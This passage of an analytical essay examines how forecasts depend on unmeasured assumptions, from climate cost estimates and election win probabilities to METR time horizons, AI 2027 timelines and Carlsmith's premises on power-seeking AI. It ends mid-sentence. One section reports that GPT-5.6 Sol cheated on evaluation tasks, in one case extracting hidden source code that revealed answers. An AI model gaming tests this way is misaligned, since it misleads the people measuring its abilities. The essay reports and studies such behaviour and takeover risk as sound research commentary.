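The federal government has since largely stopped using the estimate. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies new instructions about it (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, repeated the order's claim that the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science" in a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). The memo told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025). In passages quoted by Argus Media, Clark expected "few to none" of these cases, because the uncertainties "are too great".

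The EPA wrote its 2023 report to support a rule limiting methane from oil and gas production. The administration announced in October 2026 that it would rescind that rule, according to *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026).

Uncertainty is a weak reason to leave out an estimate, because anything without a dollar value counts as zero in a cost-benefit total. A federal appeals court made this point in 2008 about a fuel-economy standard that the government had set without valuing the reduction in emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but ruled that the value was "certainly not zero".

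The EPA has similarly stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Hirji, a Bloomberg reporter, it did so because its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision". An EPA spokesperson said that the agency still considers these benefits. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, replied that it could publish a range instead, as it had done before. A range would address the false precision, whereas giving no dollar value for the benefits leaves only the costs to industry in dollars.

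### A table that needed sorting

PoliStat, a student forecasting project, published a sensitivity table three days before the 2022 US midterm elections. PoliStat's *How precise are the win probabilities?* (2022) examines two constants, A and B, that determine how much extra uncertainty the model adds to the polls. A sets the amount for undecided voters, and B sets the amount for the model's past errors in each state. The students had set A to 2 and B to 0.08 by averaging the team's suggestions.

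With those values, the Democrat had an 86.7% chance of winning the Senate race in Illinois. The published table lists 21 combinations of the constants in no particular order, and the Democrat's chance ranges from 71.8% to 96.3%. Sorting some of the rows by B makes the pattern much clearer.

| B (past errors) | A (undecided voters) | Democrat's chance in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0402 | 2.29 | 96.3% |
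| 0.0728 | 3.30 | 86.9% |
| 0.0959 | 1.74 | 81.3% |
| 0.1244 | 1.83 | 76.0% |
| 0.1244 | 2.60 | 76.0% |
| 0.1561 | 2.93 | 71.8% |

The chance falls steadily as B rises, and A hardly matters. Two rows with the same B but different values of A have identical results. A reader of the unsorted table could easily have concluded that both constants were important.

The range also depends on which values the students tried. They say they varied B between 0.01 and 0.1, but 13 of the 21 rows use values above 0.1. Without those rows, the lowest chance rises from 71.8% to 81.3%. A table therefore needs an explanation of its limits as well as a sensible order.

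Neither constant could have made the Republican the favourite, and the same was true of the error width in Wang's forecast. The table doesn't show different splits of undecided voters, which could have changed the predicted margin. Polistat reports that raising A from 0.5 to 4 changed the Democrats' chance of a Senate majority by only 0.65 percentage points. A parameter with so little effect on the headline probability doesn't need its own table.

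### One scenario reported as a finding

In March 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford published an epidemic model whose results depended on the share of people at risk of severe illness from the coronavirus. Nobody had measured that share, but the press reported one of the model's scenarios as a finding.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a country of 60 million people has recorded 600 deaths, only people at risk of severe illness die, and the virus kills 15% of those it infects in this group. If we ignore the delay between infection and death, about 4,000 people at risk must have caught the virus. The total number of infections depends on what share of the population is at risk.

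| Share of people at risk | Total infected | Share of the population infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 6.7% |
| 0.01% | 40 million | 67% |

All three rows fit the recorded deaths equally well. A journalist who used only one row could report that almost nobody had already been infected (the first row) or that most of the country had (the last row).

Publishing several scenarios doesn't prevent this mistake if each can be quoted without its assumption. The researcher can make it less likely by stating each result and its assumption in the same sentence: "If only one person in 10,000 is at risk, two-thirds of the country has already been infected." The researcher should also explain what would settle the question. Here, an antibody survey could estimate the number of infections directly.

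### Do ranges reduce trust?

Forecasters sometimes worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

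The researchers pooled the four online experiments and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that psychologists call d.

| What readers saw with the estimate | Effect on perceived uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range made people notice the uncertainty but had little effect on trust. If trust scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.15 means that the average reader who saw the range would score at the 44th percentile of readers who saw no uncertainty, while the average reader who saw the verbal statement would score at about the 29th. The range's effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

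In the field experiment, some BBC readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, while others saw the same figure with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not detectably change trust in the number or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which used COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, similarly found that a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

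In the third of the 2020 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people trusted a range less when it had no central estimate, which is a reason to keep a headline number. In the second, halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because participants had no way to tell whether a range was wide. A forecaster who publishes 38% to 90% should therefore add that the range includes both an A lead and a B lead.

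These experiments mostly used official statistics about the present, with ranges that didn't change the main message. For example, unemployment is low at both 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers might react more strongly to a range that leaves them unsure who is ahead.

### How readers misread a chance of winning

A range of win probabilities is also harder to understand than a range of unemployment rates, because many people misread the probability itself. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed a hypothetical Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Participants saw a candidate's predicted vote share, the equivalent chance of winning, or both.

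A predicted vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Overall, 38% of participants in the experiment gave the same number for the candidate's vote share and chance of winning. The proportion was 34% among those who had seen both figures and 40% among the others. Publishing both figures seems to make people slightly less likely to confuse them.

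Half of the participants who saw a vote share also saw a 2-point margin of error, which had no effect on their judgements about the race. By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found that people notice a range when researchers ask how uncertain a number is. Readers may see a range and still ignore it when predicting who will win.

In a second study, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team, then gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Moving a team's chance of winning 20 percentage points away from even lowered turnout by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). Westwood and colleagues detected no effect from the predicted vote share.

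Real elections involve civic duty as well as money, so the effect on turnout could be quite different from the effect in the game. In the first study, about 93% of participants said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Still, the game suggests that an overconfident headline probability could affect the election as well as mislead readers.

The results from van der Bles and colleagues and from Westwood and colleagues support publishing a central estimate with its range, and vote shares alongside win probabilities. Neither group tested a sensitivity table, so their results don't show whether readers can use one to see how a forecast depends on an assumption. To test that, researchers could show people one of the four formats and ask who would be the favourite if 70% of undecided voters chose B.

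### Would a table overwhelm readers?

If many people misread a single probability, a table with 21 rows will not help them. Most visitors to a forecast want a quick answer and may leave if they have to search for it among several scenarios. Those who stay will probably treat the middle row as the forecast.

This is a good reason not to open with a table, but the forecast can still include one. The headline can come first, followed by the assumption behind it and then a table of four or five rows. The forecaster should vary only the parameter that matters most, and can put the other results in an appendix. Readers with a decision to make can then find the row they need, without the table getting in the way of those who read only the headline.

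### Would readers pick the number they like?

A 2026 EPA decision shows that this risk is real. In February the agency repealed all greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks, which it estimated would save over $1.3 trillion, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). President Trump announced that figure, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* points out that the agency's own analysis also contained costs large enough to cancel out the savings.

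Across the analysis's four scenarios, the cost to consumers ranged from $426 billion to over $1.4 trillion, according to the Daily Herald. Two scenarios counted only short-term fuel savings, and two covered a longer period, one of them with a lower oil price. The most expensive scenario gave a net cost of about $180 billion. If the $1.3 trillion in savings applies to all four, the cheapest gives a net gain of almost $900 billion. The article also quotes a warning against "cherry-picking one projected scenario out of many", but announcing the savings without any of the costs was at least as selective.

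Because the EPA published the four scenarios, outsiders could notice the omission and ask which scenario best matched the agency's usual methods. Several former officials thought it was the one with the net cost. A single figure would have given outsiders much less to examine. The scenarios still covered only part of the uncertainty, because the agency did not estimate the repeal's cost to public health and the environment.

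Publishing a single estimate doesn't stop people from choosing a convenient answer either, because they can choose between forecasters. In 2016, a Clinton supporter who wanted reassurance could prefer Princeton's 99% to FiveThirtyEight's 71%. A change of method also makes it harder to tell whether an official figure is a convenient one. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* reports that the EPA analyzed the vehicle rules in 2024 and their repeal in 2026 using different methods, so the two analyses are difficult to compare directly. If the EPA had used both methods for both decisions, it would have shown how much the results depended on the method.

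A forecaster can discourage people from quoting selectively by marking one row as the forecast and giving a reason for it. Anyone who prefers another row then has to defend a different assumption. In the election example, a supporter who quotes A's 90% chance must explain why 70% of undecided voters would choose A.

### Would a table let forecasters avoid being wrong?

If a table includes chances from 7% to 99%, the forecaster can point to a row that fits the result, whatever it is. The marked row prevents this because only its probability is scored. The forecaster also has to publish the range's limits before the vote and leave them unchanged.

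Under those rules, readers can check more of the forecast with a table than with a single number. Suppose A wins by 5 points. The marked row, which assumes an even split, predicted a lead of 2, so the forecast was off by 3 points. If interviews after the election show that 70% of undecided voters chose A, the matching row predicted a lead of 5.2, so the assumed split was wrong but the rest of the forecast was accurate. If the interviews show an even split, the error came from somewhere else. These interviews are imprecise, as Pew's 27 undecided voters in 2016 illustrate, but they can help the forecaster decide what to fix.

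### A model report for the worked election

A forecaster could publish the following report on the race between A and B.

> Candidate A has about a 70% chance of winning. The vote will probably be close, at about 51% for A and 49% for B. This forecast assumes that the 8% of voters who are undecided will split evenly. The polls do not show how they will vote, and undecided voters have favoured different parties in different elections. If A wins between 30% and 70% of the undecided, A's chance of winning is between 38% and 90%, so B could be the favourite. The 30% and 70% limits allow for a slightly more uneven split than the two-to-one split found in interviews in 2016. A is the favourite if more than three in eight undecided voters choose A.

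| Undecided voters who choose A | Predicted vote, A–B (%) | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.4–50.6 | 38% |
| 37.5% (break-even) | 50.0–50.0 | 50% |
| 50% (the forecast) | 51.0–49.0 | 69% |
| 70% | 52.6–47.4 | 90% |

> A survey that presses undecided voters to choose could change this forecast. If it suggested that only 40% of them would vote for A, A's chance would fall to 54%. If the undecided share fell to 3% and A still led by 2 points, the range would narrow to 58–79%. The forecast also assumes a typical polling error of 4 points on the margin. If that error were 6 points, A's chance would be 63%. The table does not cover cases where many undecided voters stay at home or choose a third candidate, or where the polls also underestimate the candidate most undecided voters choose.

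The headline rounds 69% to 70% to avoid false precision. The predicted vote share appears next to it so that fewer readers mistake the 70% for A's share of the vote.

The weakest part of the report is the choice of 30% and 70% as limits. Bon and colleagues estimated that Trump won about 77% of undecided voters in close states in 2016, which is above the upper limit. The estimate may include other polling errors, but a cautious forecaster could use 20% and 80% instead. A's chance would then range from 24% to 96%, while the headline and the break-even value would stay the same.

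A newspaper with space for only one sentence could print, "A has about a 70% chance of winning if undecided voters split evenly, but B is the favourite if more than five in eight of them choose B."

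## How much do AI timeline forecasts depend on unmeasured values?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. These forecasts depend on several unmeasured parameters. Some affect the measurements of today's systems, and others determine how the forecaster extrapolates from them. The forecaster may wait years to find out which assumption was wrong.

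### How METR fits a time horizon

Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, which measures what an AI system can do by how long tasks take people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon is not how long the system can work on its own, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

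METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) explains the method in a March study of its own modelling assumptions. We can write the curve as

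p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the system's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses two numbers for each system. One is h, the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The other is β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Forecasters of automation often prefer the 80% time horizon, because companies need work that succeeds more than half the time. This horizon equals h × (¼)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1, but only 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

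### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

AI systems sometimes cheat on these tasks, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test environment. METR normally counts cheating as failure. In June 2026, that choice largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

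| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) | Equivalent treatment of undecided voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 | Give them all to B |
| Discard them | 71 | 13–11,400 | Drop them |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | – | Give them all to A |

The unmeasured parameter is the fraction of these runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved the task honestly if it had not cheated. It is zero in the first row and one in the last, so those two rows are bounds. Discarding the runs means assuming that the system would have succeeded about as often in them as in its honest attempts.

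Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable system, which is why the confidence interval in the middle row is so wide. A pollster who drops undecided voters doesn't have this problem, because plenty of decided voters remain. The bounds are also much further apart than in a typical poll. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

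The appropriate row depends partly on the question. A company that wants to know how often GPT-5.6 Sol will do a task as instructed can reasonably count cheating as failure, because the company did not get the work it asked for. For a forecaster who wants to know what the system can do, 11.3 hours is a lower bound rather than a central estimate.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the true value was probably not near the top of the range, because the long-term trend and OpenAI's results on other benchmarks both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

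### Other choices in the measurement

METR's March study tested how much the results depend on the curve, the tasks and the estimates of human working time. The table shows some of the findings for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that then had the longest time horizon.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 (hours) |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 |
| Standard method, but with perfect scores on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 |
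| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 |

In the second row, better performance surprisingly leads to a shorter time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

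The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which exaggerates the horizons of the best systems. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the data and extrapolating backwards to zero error. For Opus 4.6, correcting for it could reduce the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%. Better human data would help, since METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

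Most of the changes in the study lower the standard estimate, so METR's headline figure for Opus 4.6 is near the top of its sensitivity range. The results generally stay within the published confidence intervals. Those intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the estimate depends so much on which tasks are in the suite. In January, one of the original research's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

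A large error in a time horizon can have a small effect on a forecast date. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an outside analysis, defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to that of humans. By that definition, Claude roughly matched METR's human testers. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

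The date moves so little because growth is exponential. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend is one doubling too high, and the forecast is early by one doubling time. Errors that affect only the newest systems are more serious because they also change the slope. Suppose horizons appear to grow eightfold in a year, which is a doubling every 4 months, but the last measurement should be 40% lower. The true growth is then 4.8-fold, a doubling every 5.3 months. Extending the uncorrected trend by another ten or eleven doublings would make the forecast about a year and a half too early. METR found that errors in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so these errors may be changing the slope in this way.

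### The assumptions behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its timelines model forecast when there would be a superhuman coder, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

One version of the model extended METR's trend until the time horizon reached the length required for a superhuman coder. The forecaster had to make assumptions about that length and about whether growth would stay exponential, with each doubling taking the same time. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon can become infinite at a finite date. Superexponential growth had a weight of 45% in the model. A second version started from the date when AI systems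 would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, then added the estimated time to get from there to real work at an AI company.

A simple calculation shows how the required length and the growth curve interact. If the current horizon is H, the required one is R and the doubling time is d, exponential growth takes

d × log₂(R/H).

The next table starts from the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, which was about 70 minutes in February 2026, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. Unlike the real model, it leaves out any acceleration from AI systems helping with research.

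| Required 80% horizon | Months needed if it doubles every 5.5 months | Months needed if it doubles every 4 months | Months needed if the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 39 | 29 | 21 |
| 1 working year | 59 | 43 | 27 |
| 3 working years | 68 | 49 | 29 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 40 |

With a constant doubling time of 4 months, lowering the required length from three years to one moves the forecast date 6 months earlier. If the doublings get shorter, the date moves only 2 months earlier, because the later doublings pass so quickly. A reader who accepts the assumption in the last column can therefore be quite unsure about the required length without being very unsure about the date.

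We can't determine from METR's data which column is right. A task that takes a working year is more than 60 times longer than any task in the suite. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against strong acceleration in that period, but weaker evidence about the next ten doublings.

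### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal found mistakes in the code and also objected to some of the assumptions. The most important was the weight on superexponential growth, which titotal thought had too little justification. Titotal also showed that many curves fit METR's past data but lead to very different futures, and that the model described the past poorly when run backwards.

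Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the model's authors, accepted some of this criticism. One bug affected how the model increased AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing it delayed the median arrival by about 9 months and made the model fit the past much better. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also found problems. In the version based on METR's trend, all the corrections and improvements together moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

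Only a third of that 27-month delay came from correcting the mistake titotal found. The rest came from other fixes and improvements to the model, so the full delay does not measure how wrong the code was. The full delay is still larger than the effect of most parameters in the table. A sensitivity analysis of the original model would have missed the mistake, because every run would have used the same faulty code.

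Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected the criticism of superexponential growth. They argued that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also expected very long tasks to resemble each other more than short ones do. A 2,000-year task requires much the same planning and error correction as a 1,000-year task, whereas a two-minute task may require knowledge that a one-minute task does not. They concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

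The argument about infinity shows that growth must speed up eventually if AI systems are to surpass people at tasks of every length. But the date of a superhuman coder depends on whether growth speeds up before the time horizon reaches a working year, which the argument doesn't show. Titotal also doubted that growth could be as fast as the model implies. With the model's median settings and superexponential growth starting immediately, the time horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and titotal could not see what would change in an AI company in that time.

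This disagreement is about a parameter, and the same data are consistent with both views. The code error was different, because both sides agreed on it once someone pointed it out. Parameters that forecasters set by judgement fall between these two cases. Lifland said he had tried not to tune these parameters to match his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

### From three years to one

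The AI Futures Project later built a new model called the AI Futures Model and began publishing regular updates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that an AI company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.

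Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. The forecasts also changed because the team had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added measurements of three recent systems.

The table above lets us compare the two changes to Kokotajlo's initial values, a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time. Lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about 9 months, and shortening the doubling time alone brings it forward by 18 or 19. Both changes together bring it forward by about 25 months, and the faster doubling accounts for 65% to 75% of that, depending on which change we make first. The actual forecast moved by roughly 18 months. It differs from these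 figures because the AI Futures Model also includes superexponential growth and the effect of AI on research.

METR's data support the doubling time much better than they do the required horizon. Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast twice, once as a new measurement in the trend and once as Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the required horizon. That would count the same evidence twice unless he learned something from the system's everyday work that METR's tasks did not measure.

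By August the team had questioned this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and that these disagreements can lead to "vastly different predictions".

One proposed alternative is to use coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of engineers at AI companies. The method extrapolates the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and it has to double three times to reach an uplift of 5 or four times to reach an uplift of 9. Uplift has the advantage of measuring real work rather than test tasks, but the forecaster still has to assume how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

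### The forecasts of November 2026

In November the team's forecasts moved again, mainly because of one new estimate. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Its guess was that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times.

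The forecasters then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters considered it likely in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their methods gave a range of dates.

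| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each gain in general AI capability brings, using staff reports of past uplift | December 2027 |
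| The same method, assuming that almost all the speed-up came in the past 12 months | July 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates in the table span about a year and a half. The two rows that use the same method differ by five months because of an assumption about the recent past. The date in the first row moves later if the model must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that estimate implies slower growth than in most of the remaining runs.

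The first row also relies on a small share of the model's runs. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. Selecting the runs that match the new evidence is valid if the model's structure is sound. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt its structure, and if the structure is wrong, the few remaining runs may be a poor guide to what happens next.

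The value of 1.7 is very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

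Other evidence from the same month points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings and METR's assessment therefore mostly concern different companies and may both be right.

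METR has also tried to measure work that a computer cannot mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters of automated research have to assume how quickly skill at tasks with clear answers will carry over to tasks like these.

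People who accept most of the new evidence can still weigh it differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

Most of these forecasts also need an assumption about what happens once AI does the research. Research takes labour to think of ideas and computing power to test them. AI systems could greatly increase the supply of labour while the number of chips stays about the same. Research could keep accelerating if the extra labour can replace computing power, for example by designing better experiments. Otherwise, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

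Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour and K is computing power, both set to 1 at the start, a standard formula for research output is

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here a is the weight on computing power. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is available. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1, where the inputs are substitutes, or when σ is exactly 1, where the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

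In the next table, computing power is fixed and a is one half. Each row first increases labour until research output is 1.7 times its starting level, matching Lifland and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic, and then increases labour another tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour needed for 1.7 times the output | Output after another tenfold increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | 2.0 times |
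| 1 | 2.9 times | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 9.3 times |

All three rows are consistent with a speed-up of 1.7 today but lead to very different futures. In the first row, research is already close to its ceiling of twice the starting output. To know which row applies, a forecaster would need to know how much the effective supply of labour has grown, which is hard to measure when AI does some tasks very well and others badly.

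Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the history of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their first specification, labour and computing power are substitutes. They are complements in the second, which accounts for realistic experiments needing more computing power as the leading AI models grow. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore depends on the choice of specification, which is a case of structural uncertainty.

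The November evidence rules out some of the lowest ceilings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, even though growth in computing power has not accelerated. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.7 on computing power, for example, extra labour could never raise output above 1.4 times its starting level, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. But Davidson considers it plausible that computing power will hold research back somewhat later, as in the first row of the table. He also notes that some improved algorithms may emerge only when companies train larger models, which would make chips more important.

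Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on more than the elasticity. Better AI has to supply much more research labour, that labour has to raise total research effort, and that effort has to produce enough further improvement in AI. Davidson became much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the other two. He concludes that the evidence makes self-accelerating progress more likely but that it "still could go either way". Even without self-accelerating progress, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

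### Who tests these forecasts?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the field lacks independent validation of influential models and has no resolved forecasts for checking its calibration. They recommend that outsiders test the models' main assumptions, run transparent sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with results as they arrive. Large language models wrote most of the first draft, with researchers directing, checking and revising it.

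The review also shows that surveys of experts have the same problem. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines. Rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Some of the testing that Sarma and colleagues want is already possible. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can try other assumptions. The AI Futures Project has a website where visitors can change its model's parameters and see how the forecast dates change. The site also keeps individual forecasters' settings, so a reader can check which values led to Kokotajlo's August forecast. This is more than most election forecasters offer, and it lets a reader build a sensitivity table like the ones above.

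Users of an interactive model still have to decide which values are plausible. It is easiest to change one parameter at a time, so users can miss interactions that a global sensitivity analysis would detect, such as the one between the required horizon and the growth curve. Changing the settings also does not reveal mistakes in the code.

Titotal and Johnson did look for mistakes of that kind, and the AI 2027 bounty programme paid each of them $500. Their work was independent and changed the forecast by more than two years, but it came after *AI 2027* was published and depended on two people choosing to spend time on it. The November update tested the model against new evidence, as the RAND review recommends. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had not predicted METR's estimate. They looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but could not reach a firm conclusion.

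## How much do estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on undetermined values?

The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on when advanced AI arrives and on what happens afterwards. Nobody has seen AI take power from humanity, so forecasters have to assume most of the values in the calculation. One of the most influential published estimates multiplies six such values.

### Carlsmith's six premises

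*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, which need not mean extinction. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research.

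The argument has six premises. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column shows what the final estimate would be if that premise's probability were set to 1 and the others were left unchanged.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Final estimate if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
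| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

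The chance that all six premises are true is

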